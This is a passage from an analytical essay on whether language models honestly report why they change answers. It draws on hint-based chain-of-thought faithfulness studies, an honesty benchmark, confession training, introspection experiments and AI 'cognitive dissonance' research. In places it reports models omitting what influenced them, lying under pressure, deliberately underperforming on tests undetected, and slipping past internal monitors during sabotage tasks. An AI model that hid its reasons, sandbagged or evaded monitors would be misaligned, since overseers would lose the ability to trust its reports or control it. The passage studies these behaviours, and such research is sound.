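| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

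The large gap for the professor's opinion probably arises because a model can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. It might write that a professor favours B, say it will work the problem out for itself, and then assemble arguments for B. A word search would count this as an acknowledgement. Claude's question is a better measure of candour, because the user wants to know what changed the answer. By that measure, the models disclosed the influence of the two social hints least often, and those hints most resemble a user objecting or a model standing by its earlier answer.

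DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 per cent of hints in Young's study and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young attributes the higher figure to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. The newer figures are therefore not evidence that models became more candid between 2025 and 2026.

Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that tests of faithfulness tend to treat a single run as decisive, although a model can answer the same question differently on another try. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at a temperature of 0, which reduces this variation but does not remove it. Each type of hint appeared in 5,976 runs. If the model switched to the hinted answer by chance in 2 per cent of these, that would account for about 120 of the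 650 switches after the hint about an earlier answer, and in those cases the model would have had no influence to report. Excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 35.5 to about 44 per cent, still the lowest in the table.

Models that work as agents meet hints in other places, such as emails and web pages they retrieve. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each model received evidence of the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as a browsing history. Among the answers that matched those leanings, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models did this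 more often when the evidence was in the user's message than when identical text came from a tool, and more often for summaries than for raw material. The difference between message and tool was 0.08 for GLM 5.2 and 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

Each topic had only two sides, so some answers may have matched the user's leanings without any tailoring. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out questions on which the model took a firm side without being given the evidence. Their result suggests that a model that changed its answer to Sydney because of a page it found would be less likely to say why than one that changed it because the user objected.

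### Whether leaving out a cause is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A transformer's answer depends on a vast number of small calculations, and a few sentences of English can cover only some of them. They repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the explanations failed. When they replaced the failed explanations with three dots, more than 20 per cent of the answers changed in many settings, so the explanations had helped to produce those answers even though they did not mention the hint.

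They also generated 128 explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ would mention the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of explanations that led to the hinted answer, and $c$ is the number of those explanations that mentioned the hint. For hints about a professor, the average for Gemma 3 4B was close to 0.9 with 16 attempts. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase to mean that many omissions are due to compression. But a model could reach 0.9 in 16 attempts while mentioning the hint only about 13 per cent of the time, since $1 - 0.866^{16}$ is 0.9. A user sees one reply, and a person who gave her real reason one time in seven would not seem candid. The result is better evidence that the model can mention the hint than that its usual explanation is adequate. For hints in metadata or visual markings,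 extra attempts made little difference.

Their last experiments suggest that an unmentioned hint can work partly through the explanation. A professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for B, and those arguments might then lead it to answer B. The explanation would accurately give part of the cause but leave out why the model started arguing for B. In the Canberra exchange, a user who learned that the model had looked for reasons to support Sydney only because he had named it would give those reasons much less weight.

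A model can also mention an influence in its reasoning but leave it out of the answer the user reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the models' reasoning and visible answers separately for hint-related words. Among 10,506 answers that followed a misleading hint, 55.4 per cent had such words only in the reasoning, 32.4 per cent in both places, 0.5 per cent only in the answer and 11.8 per cent in neither. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its reasoning in 93 per cent of cases and in none of its answers.

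This may not be withholding, because the word lists included "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which a model can easily use without referring to a hint. The reasoning was also far longer than the answers, so it was more likely to contain one of these words by accident. And the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer but did not ask them to explain it. A student who ticks B on an exam paper is not hiding how she reached that answer. A stricter test would be to ask the model why it chose its answer and compare the reply with its reasoning. Young suggests that the pattern comes from training that rewards only the final answer, rather than from intentional deception.

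### Reasoning that developers find harder to monitor

An explanation can be unfaithful in ways that a hint test won't catch. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three kinds of unfaithful reasoning. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it, which hint tests can reveal. It may need the extra computation from writing more text, even though the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can look for this by altering the text and checking whether performance drops as expected. Or the model may carry information in its exact wording, in which case a paraphrase with the same meaning would lower its performance. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers reports a full set of such tests.

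This matters to developers because they read models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour. How well this works is called monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without detection and could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Davies and Bearman add that, according to the model's system card, Astra can complete many more tasks without writing out any reasoning.

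These findings don't show that Astra is less candid with ordinary users. The evasion came mostly from tests in which OpenAI had instructed the model to evade, and OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But the findings do make candour harder to check. If Astra told a user that it had changed its answer because the user was right, its written reasoning would be weaker evidence of whether that was true than Sol's would have been. Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version when given the most effective prompt, and Google's finding that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

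### Honesty without accuracy

A model that gets more facts right will make fewer false statements even if it is no more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) separates accuracy from honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when nobody gives it a reason to lie. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept as true. A model is inaccurate if its belief is false. For example, a model that says Australia's capital is Sydney is inaccurate but honest if it believes this, but it is lying if it believes the capital is Canberra and says Sydney to mislead someone.

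The researchers first give the model a task that creates a reason to misstate a fact, such as writing a press statement for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. To estimate the model's belief, they ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral replies conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief about the fact. Another model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. The pressure takes six forms, one of which, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), tests whether a model stands by a falsehood it has already produced.

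Among the leading models of early 2025, the share of cases counted as lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These rates are too old to describe current systems, but the distinction between accuracy and honesty still holds.

Calling these statements lies assumes more than the comparison can show. Ren and colleagues treat consistent answers as belief, which a dispositionalist might accept but a representationalist would not. They also wrote the situations so that deception would be the natural purpose of the reply, but did not test whether the model intended to deceive anyone. A model that drafts a misleading statement for a client may be doing something closer to ghostwriting than to lying, although a human ghostwriter who knew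 the facts would share the blame.

The benchmark also covers only false statements, so a model could pass it while leaving out the reason it changed its answer. The researchers avoided prompts that might change what the model believes, such as claims of new evidence, whereas the question in the Canberra exchange is whether the objection changed the model's belief. Asking the model about Australia in a new conversation would show what it believed before the objection, but it might have believed something different when it wrote "you are right."

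### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to train models to report their own misbehaviour. After its main answer, the model produces a second output, called a confession, which OpenAI's researchers reward only for honesty. Boaz Barak and three colleagues, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line on which a model can turn itself in. A model that cheated on the original task keeps its reward for that task and can earn another by admitting what it did. Barak and his colleagues hope this will make honesty the easiest way to earn the second reward.

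Whether a model can be candid about why it changed its answer depends on whether its training process can distinguish honest reports from dishonest ones. *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a sceptical reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that training models to confess can help while they are bad at predicting which falsehoods they can get away with. But if a capable model reports that nothing went wrong, checking that report may be as hard as checking the original answer. Training would then reward reports that look honest, and a model might learn to admit a minor fault and leave out a serious one.

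OpenAI's term "confession" describes the format of the output well enough, since the model reports faults in its own work, but it also interprets that output. A person who confesses knew what she did, recognises that it was wrong and gives up some advantage by admitting it. The training doesn't require any of this of the model, and it deliberately removes the disadvantage of admitting a fault. The model might also find the fault by rereading its answer, as any other reader could. "Self-report" would name the method without these implications. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* goes further than "confession" by suggesting that the method compels a model to reveal what it knows.

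Researchers could test whether confessions draw on anything besides the transcript by asking a different model of similar ability to list the faults in the same transcript. If the second model did just as well, the confessions would still be useful, but they would not be evidence that the first model had special access to its own conduct.

### Access to internal states

A model's statement that it is a transformer is correct, but the model could have learned this from text about language models. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or process that helped cause the report. This definition excludes lucky guesses and descriptions that would suit any similar system, but it does not require consciousness.

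Researchers can test whether a model's report causally depends on an internal state by changing that state and checking whether the report changes with it. Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) by injecting patterns that represent particular concepts into a model's internal state. The researchers told the model that they might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it noticed one. On some trials they injected nothing. Models sometimes reported an injection correctly and named the concept. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 identified a pattern that represented text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested, but even their reports were highly unreliable.

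The trials without an injection are essential, because a model that always said yes would appear to detect every injection. The timing of the reports matters too, because steering a model towards a concept tends to make it write about that concept, and it could then infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought at the start of its reply, before it had written anything revealing. It also described the injection as overly intense and unnatural, but Anthropic warns that such details may be embellishments prompted by the instructions. One reply can contain both a claim caused by the internal state and a description the model made up.

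*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) follows up these experiments with a prompt that tells the model to expect an injection on half the trials. It scores separately whether the model reports an injection and whether it also names the right concept. This is useful because an injection might make "yes" more likely without giving the model any information about the injection, but it is harder to explain a correct name that way. Even perfect scores would show access only to artificial patterns that the model had been told to look for, not that it could tell whether the user's objection or its own reasoning had changed its answer about Canberra.

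More direct evidence about explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reason that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer to predict the model's answers to similar questions. They had 18 models make judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each would say about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

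$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or one third. The 18 models had gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, so their explanations usually contained information about how they would behave. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose to stay on course, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

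Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave gains that were 1.7 to 4.3 points higher, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers see this as evidence that models have privileged access to how they decide. The advantage is small, since the other models' explanations gave between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain. It may also not require privileged access, because the same training that made a model give great weight to chest pain could have made it write that chest pain is important, without the model examining any particular decision. The explanation would then be accurate because training had shaped both it and the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* considers it unlikely that models' explanations of themselves come from genuine introspection.

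On present evidence, a model's statement "I am less sure" is more likely to be introspective than "because you are right". The swapping experiments by Kumaran and colleagues indicate that, in Gemma, a state formed earlier helps cause such a report of confidence. Nobody has shown a comparable link between what makes a model change its answer and the reason it then gives.

### People who misreport their reasons

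People often get the causes of their own choices wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and almost all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation don't observe the cause of their choice and instead give a plausible reason, often the same one an outsider would suggest. One of Young's hints also used position, by moving the wrong answer to the top of the list, but it changed too few answers for a useful comparison.

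Comsa and Shanahan also cite work on choice blindness by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, who asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Many did not notice the switch and explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected. A developer can do much the same to a model by writing an answer into its side of the transcript and asking it to explain its choice.

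The comparison with people gives a good reason not to treat every unfaithful explanation as a lie. The shoppers were sincere and had minds, so a model's failure to report what influenced it doesn't show that it was insincere or had no beliefs. But the shoppers' mistakes give no reason to think that models have the access to the causes of their choices that people lack. The comparison covers only those causes. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they are currently thinking and feeling, and whether models have anything similar is a separate question. The comparison also doesn't make a model's explanations safe to rely on. Developers can compare a model's decisions across many cases, just as an employer who knows that interviewers misjudge their own reasons for rejecting candidates can compare their decisions across many candidates.

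A person who knows about these experiments can still be candid by admitting that she isn't sure why she changed her mind. A model could reply, "I changed my answer after you named Sydney, but I can't tell whether I had a good reason." But training could teach a model to write this after every concession, so the sentence alone would be weak evidence of candor. To test the model further, researchers could vary what changes its answer, using only a city's name in some conversations, an official announcement in others and a long argument in the rest. If the model's account changed to match the actual cause, even when an outside reader of the transcript would have guessed wrong, we could reasonably call the account candid.

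## What human-like patterns of updating show

Gemma was less likely to change an answer when the transcript showed that answer as its own, and people also tend to stand by their earlier choices. We explain this in people by saying that they have committed themselves to a view and want to be consistent. Someone might explain Gemma's behavior the same way, arguing that because the model changes its answers in the same pattern as people in that psychological state, it must be in that state too.

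This argument is deductively invalid because something else could produce the pattern. People who have been out in the rain have wet hair, but a man with wet hair may have just had a shower. Logicians call this affirming the consequent. The resemblance may still be evidence, just as a man's wet hair makes it somewhat more likely that he has been out in the rain.

### From matching behaviour to matching mechanism

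Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare artificial neural networks with brains. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) rewrote some of the field's published arguments in formal logic. In their reconstruction, researchers assume that if a network's output correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, then the network does what humans do. They then observe a correlation and conclude that the network does what humans do. That argument is valid, but Guest and Martin doubt that anyone explicitly believes the assumption about something as complex as a brain. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* states the more plausible converse, that a network that closely resembled the brain could reproduce the brain's activity. But inferring from this premise that a network resembles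 the brain because it reproduces the brain's activity affirms the consequent again.

*Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain* discusses a much simpler system that reproduced a human pattern. When people listen to a steady stream of short sentences, their brain activity has rhythms that match the rate of the words, phrases and sentences. Frank and Yang produced the same rhythms from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent single words, without representing any sentence as a whole. The brain may still represent whole sentences, but the rhythms alone can't establish whether it does.

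Guest and Martin also complain that researchers apply their assumption selectively. Altering a photograph of a panda in ways no person would notice can make a network classify it as a gibbon. Researchers who count matches as evidence that a network works like a person should count such mistakes as evidence that it doesn't, but they usually conclude that the network needs better training or a different design.

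### Four explanations of a resemblance

A model might update like a person because it has a state with the same causes and effects as human confidence or commitment. It might instead reproduce a pattern from human writing without having such a state. Fine-tuning might also have rewarded the pattern, or any competent system might update this way on the same task.

The task probably best explains many resemblances between people and AI systems. *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* reports that people and GPT-4 both did worst on open-ended questions, which may only mean that open-ended questions are hard. Any system that combines evidence well will give more weight to an adviser who is usually right. Mistakes that people and AI systems share are more informative, because the task does not require them.

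*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* reports that people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last than when it came first, although the effect was much smaller in GPT-5.2. An ideal observer would not make this mistake. If the odds of guilt start even, and one piece of evidence triples them while another halves them, they end at 1.5 to 1, a probability of 0.60, in either order.

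A rule simple enough for a spreadsheet can produce the mistake. Suppose a system discounts old evidence by taking the square root of the current odds before multiplying by the next likelihood ratio. It ends with a probability of guilt of 0.68 if the incriminating evidence comes last and 0.46 if it comes first. Even a shared mistake can have different causes. People might make this one because they forget earlier evidence, while a model might make it because of how it weights recent text.

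The effects of fine-tuning are hard to isolate. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* reports that models' answers often became more socially desirable when the models could recognise the questionnaire. OpenAI's o1 scored in the range for hazardous drinking until it could recognise the alcohol questionnaire, and then its scores fell. People shade their answers because they want to look good. Human raters might have taught the models to do the same, but the researchers could not check this because OpenAI keeps its training data private. The GPT-4o models' answers also shifted a lot on mental health but little, or in the opposite direction, on alcohol, which a general wish to look good would not obviously explain.

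Imitation and shared organisation can overlap, because a model might have learned to predict how people revise their beliefs by developing something that works like belief revision. To compare the two explanations, we have to define "imitation" as reproducing the outward pattern without a corresponding internal state.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.20 to shared organisation ($S$) and 0.80 to imitation ($I$), ignoring the other explanations. She then learns of a resemblance $R$ that has a probability of 0.9 under shared organisation and 0.8 under imitation. By Bayes' theorem,

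$$P(S\mid R)=\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2+0.8\times 0.8}\approx 0.22$$

The resemblance has hardly changed her view, because it was almost as likely under imitation as under shared organisation. Suppose she instead learns that researchers altered a state inside the model, and its later answers changed as they would if the state were a belief. If this result has a probability of 0.8 under shared organisation and 0.2 under imitation, her probability of shared organisation rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

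These numbers are invented, but they show why a long list of resemblances can be weak evidence. Ten independent resemblances as weak as $R$ would raise the probability only from 0.20 to about 0.45. Real resemblances would probably not be independent, since a model that has picked up one human habit from text has probably picked up others.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Psychologists have found that people can talk themselves into a view. Someone who opposes a policy but agrees to write an essay defending it often likes the policy better afterwards, especially if she thinks she chose to write it. If her boss ordered her to write it, she can attribute the essay to the order and keep her opinion. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, explains the change as a result of the discomfort of acting against one's own views. According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory,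 no discomfort is needed, because people infer their attitudes from what they see themselves do.

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o. Their first study used 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o wrote an essay in favour of Vladimir Putin in 50 of them, an essay against him in another 50, and an essay on a statistics topic in the remaining 50, which served as a control. It then rated Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision, each on a seven-point scale. The researchers described the ratings as an unrelated task and told GPT-4o not to base them on the essay. They converted the ratings to a scale on which 0 is the average of all the conversations and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The average rating was 1.04 after a favourable essay, 0.00 after the control and −1.03 after a hostile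 one.

The second study used 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups. In three groups, GPT-4o read "You can freely choose which type of essay to write", and when the subject was Putin, the prompt added that the researchers needed more essays of one kind. In the other three groups, it received an order, such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

| Essay | Rating after an order | Rating after a choice | Shift from control after an order | Shift from control after a choice |
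|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | +0.01 | – | – |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 | −0.81 | −1.09 |

Offering a choice increased the shift by almost 0.3 in each direction. Lehr and colleagues had predicted that it would make no difference, because a machine presumably has no sense of itself as an agent. They reason that an effect of choice implies an agent who chooses, at least as a point of reference, and conclude that GPT-4o has developed "some functional analog to the human sense of self".

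GPT-4o's ratings varied between days and between accounts, so the researchers ran the conversations in sets, one from each group, with each set on a single day and account. They asked each question about Putin in a separate branch of the conversation so that earlier ratings could not affect later ones. They also had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how favourable they were. The effect of choice was about as large after they adjusted for these ratings, so better essays probably did not cause it.

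The large effect sizes that Lehr and colleagues report do not necessarily mean that GPT-4o's ratings moved further along the seven-point scale than a person's would have. The study uses Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread within the groups. Between favourable and hostile essays, $d$ was 4.18 when GPT-4o was given a choice and 3.23 when it was not, far above anything in research on people. But repeated runs of one model probably vary much less than a group of people do, and a smaller spread gives a larger $d$.

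About three quarters of the shift occurred even when GPT-4o had no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this differs from people, who change their attitudes little after an order. They suggest that favourable text in a conversation may simply make later text more favourable, which they call a context window effect. They regard only the extra shift after a choice as human-like.

That extra shift could also come from the wording. The order to write a favourable essay specified three times which kind was required and ended with an insistent request. The choice prompt mentioned a shortage of such essays, then asked for a case that Putin was "either a good or a bad leader". GPT-4o also rated Putin slightly lower after an order to write about statistics than after a freer request, though neither prompt mentioned him. Researchers could separate the effects of choice and tone by using a forceful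 prompt that offers a choice ("I insist that you pick one") in some conversations and a polite request for one kind of essay in others.

GPT-4o could show an effect of choice without having a self. A reader who learns that someone chose to praise Putin will expect her to like him more than someone who was ordered to praise him. A model that predicts what such a writer would say next could therefore rate Putin higher after a choice. Bem's account of people is similar, except that a person infers her own attitude, while the model infers the attitude of a character in a transcript. GPT-4o may share something important with people if Bem is right about them, but if Festinger is right, the human effect comes from discomfort, which the experiment did not examine.

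Lehr and colleagues describe the behaviour as most likely "a kind of emergent mimicry of human characteristics". They say that it is not evidence of consciousness or free will and that nobody knows how closely it reflects the human mechanism. These limits are hard to reconcile with their statement that GPT-4o has the beginnings of a human-like drive towards consistency. They also changed "cognitive consistency" in the preprint's title to "cognitive dissonance" in the journal version. The first term describes a pattern, and the second, in Festinger's theory, is the discomfort that causes it. *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) says that AI can apparently rival humans in irrationality.

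### The critics' experiment

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, once on the ChatGPT website and twice through OpenAI's programming interface. In some conversations GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user supplied it. The ratings moved toward the essay's position in both cases. Someone who only reads an essay has not acted against her own views, so dissonance would not explain a change in her opinion. Cummins and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to whatever text is in the conversation.

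This is good evidence about the shift in the first study, but Cummins and colleagues did not vary whether GPT-4o had a choice. Lehr and colleagues had already suggested that context might explain the basic shift, and they based their main claim on the effect of choice. The next step would be to combine the two designs. If offering a choice increased the shift even when the user supplied the essay, the increase could not be due to the model having chosen to write the essay. This comparison matters because the source of a text can sometimes make a difference. In the advice study, Gemma stopped favouring a visible answer when the researchers attributed it to another model.

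Cummins and colleagues also argue that the context window cannot be a rival hypothesis because it is part of how models work. Every effect in a conversation passes through the text the model receives. They are right that Lehr and colleagues should not have treated "context" and "selfhood" as competing explanations. But for the same reason, tracing an effect to the context does not rule out a psychological description of it, just as tracing a person's change of attitude to her neurons does not show that she has no attitudes. Cummins and colleagues' stronger point is that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's output, and Lehr and colleagues gave no evidence that the effect of choice was different from the effects of such changes.

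In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics a human effect, and they deny treating it as a person. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Even if they are right about the data, mimicry does not show whether the model has any state like the one behind the effect in humans.

### Markers that a model can learn from text

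*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin and colleagues, 2023) tested people and a much older model, GPT-3, on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate previously seen statements as truer. The effect was very consistent across statements in people but varied more in GPT-3. A general mechanism that makes familiar statements seem true should work on almost any statement, so the variation might mean that GPT-3 was responding to particular wordings. However, Griffin and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and were not fully confident that another set would give the same result.

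Griffin and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with readers in an earlier international study of news written in a populist style. They prompted GPT-3 to respond as readers with specific characteristics, including nationality. The original participants read the news in their own languages, but GPT-3 always received it in English. Griffin and colleagues thought it would be better to use the original languages. If a model behaves like a Spanish reader only because it is described as Spanish in the prompt, the result may reflect what people write about Spaniards.

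The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews have raised a related problem about tests for feelings. An animal that nurses a wound gives some evidence of pain, but a chatbot that describes its pain gives much less, because its training text was full of descriptions by people who had felt pain. It could have learned to produce the usual signs of pain without feeling any. The same problem applies to belief and confidence, since the training text contains many arguments in which people hedge, concede or refuse to change their minds, as well as descriptions of the psychology experiments themselves.

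The same behaviour is stronger evidence of shared organisation in an animal than in a model, because an animal cannot have learned it from human writing. Lehr and colleagues cite studies that found dissonance-like effects in monkeys and rats. If the probability of a resemblance without shared organisation were 0.1 instead of 0.8, observing one would raise the probability of shared organisation from 0.20 to 0.69.

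The argument is weaker when a model's behaviour goes well beyond its training text. Millière and Buckner discuss "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast database. Real models differ because they can memorise only a limited amount and they produce new text. A more careful sceptic says that models succeed mainly on problems similar to their training examples, a claim that can be tested only with dissimilar problems. Even if the sceptic is right about a particular resemblance to human updating, and it is therefore poor evidence that the model has a belief, the model may still have one.

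### Similarity of task, algorithm and material

Two systems can be alike in what they do, in the steps they follow or in what they are made of. The neuroscientist David Marr called these the computational, algorithmic and implementational levels, and *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* builds on his scheme. One child might find 6 × 17 by adding 17 six times, and another by adding 60 and 42, so they perform the same task with different algorithms. A computer program that also adds 60 and 42 uses the second child's algorithm but is made of different material.

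Updating means revising a probability when new evidence arrives. One algorithm multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio, while another averages everything heard so far. A third copies the last opinion offered, which often looks sensible if the last speaker is usually right. These algorithms can give similar answers in an easy experiment and very different ones elsewhere.

Theories of belief differ on how similar an AI must be to a human for a psychological word to apply. For a functionalist, the AI's states must play the same role as the human ones, which involves some similarity of algorithm but none of material. An interpretivist could accept similar behaviour, provided it held up across many situations. Only someone who thinks beliefs require a living brain would insist on similar material. These distinctions are not perfectly sharp, and philosophers and scientists dispute both what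 Marr's levels mean and whether he left any out.

Models that respond to the same challenge may differ internally. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Lerman (2026) gave four models conflicting evidence about 12 health claims and measured how easily each was persuaded. The models differed considerably, although none moved much on clearly false claims. Lerman also measured internal uncertainty in the two open-weight models and found that it related to persuasion differently in each. She calls the conflict between a model's view and new evidence a form of cognitive dissonance. Lehr and colleagues use the same term for what happens after a model writes an essay, so the shared term is not evidence that the two studies found the same mechanism.

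### Tests that separate the explanations

Unfamiliar material makes imitation less likely. Researchers could replace Putin with an invented politician, describe her policies in the prompt and have the model write about her. The model could not then draw on existing opinions about her, though it might still recognise the experiment. A better test would also disguise the procedure, perhaps by having an agent choose between two suppliers and later evaluate both. Millière and Buckner recommend combining new material with controls for superficial cues, because a model can answer correctly by relying on such cues.

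Changing the supposed cause is a stronger test. According to *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), people given a chance to affirm an important personal value usually show much less attitude change in dissonance experiments, or none. A model might show the same pattern, but it could have learned it from published accounts of the finding. Interventions on internal activity avoid this problem. Researchers could find the activity that distinguishes an essay the model chose to write from one it was ordered to write, copy it into a conversation about another subject and see whether the model's later ratings shift. Swapping activity in this way changed Gemma's stated confidence, which is better evidence of a state like confidence than any resemblance between its answers and people's.

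*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* instead builds the psychology in, using language models to simulate people according to three theories of attitude change. The simulated people went through classic experiments in which participants rate items after a difficult choice between them, do a boring task, or expect to have to eat a worm. A minimal version without any of the theories showed no attitude change in any condition, so putting a language model through these procedures does not automatically produce human-like attitude change. GPT-4o's shift may have depended on the particular prompts, the model, or the essay in the conversation.

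Each explanation also predicts where the resemblance should break down. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a printed word, which is harder when the word names another colour. PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test* reports that when researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images containing between one and 40 words, the models' performance collapsed as the demands increased. A study that used only very short lists could have missed this. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven earlier models classic reasoning problems and found that their wrong answers often differed from the usual human ones, and that the models contradicted themselves from one run to the next. Counting only the wrong answers would have made the models look more human than they were.

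Finally, a state such as commitment should affect more than one task. If GPT-4o had something like a drive towards consistency, it should rate Putin more highly after praising him and also rate an item more highly after choosing it. Altering that drive should change both effects. Millière and Buckner describe a network, trained by Lake and Baroni in 2023, that followed new instructions as accurately as people and made characteristically human errors, but critics then found that it failed on trivial variations, such as a request for more repetitions than it had seen in training. It had matched people's successes and mistakes on one set of problems without acquiring their general ability.

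### When a model does not update like a person

The opposite argument is that models do not have confidence because they do not update as people do. In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements*, people's confidence fell as questions became harder, while GPT-4's stayed high and hardly changed. The study suggests that people and GPT-4 produce confidence by fundamentally different mechanisms. That may be true of GPT-4's stated confidence, but this is only one measure, and a model can have a graded state that its statements do not reflect.

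Even a real difference in mechanism would not show that AI systems lack beliefs. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* notes that failing to reproduce the brain's activity is evidence that a model is not equivalent to the brain. But a system can have beliefs without being equivalent to a human brain, as dogs presumably do. An ideal observer would ignore the order of the evidence and would not favour an answer for being its own. It would update very differently from a person, but its better reasoning would be no reason to deny that it had credences. Likewise, GPT-5.2's smaller order effect makes it less like a person but no less likely to have beliefs.

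A model may also have an ability that it does not use when a person would. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* suggests that GPT models can work out what other people think but do not do so spontaneously to resolve uncertainty. A person deciding whether to approach or avoid a stranger has good reason to resolve uncertainty quickly, but a chatbot that only answers questions does not, so the same ability could show up differently in its behaviour.

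Some definitions of psychological terms are designed to cover such differences. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) defines inference as a move from some representations to another that we can judge as rational or irrational, in the context of information relevant to an organism. This requires neither consciousness nor language, so animals and perhaps some artificial systems can make inferences, and people can make them unconsciously. The reference to an organism could exclude a chatbot that has no needs of its own, regardless of whether its pattern of updating looks human.

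A difference between people and models counts against a psychological word when the word requires the feature that differs. Calling a state confidence would be misleading if it never changed with the evidence and never affected what the model said or did, however human the model sounded. People often favour their own earlier answers, but "confidence" does not require this, so a model could lack the habit and still be confident. Researchers should decide before an experiment which differences would count against the word. Otherwise they can treat every match as support and every mismatch as a fault to fix in the next model, a practice Guest and Martin criticise.
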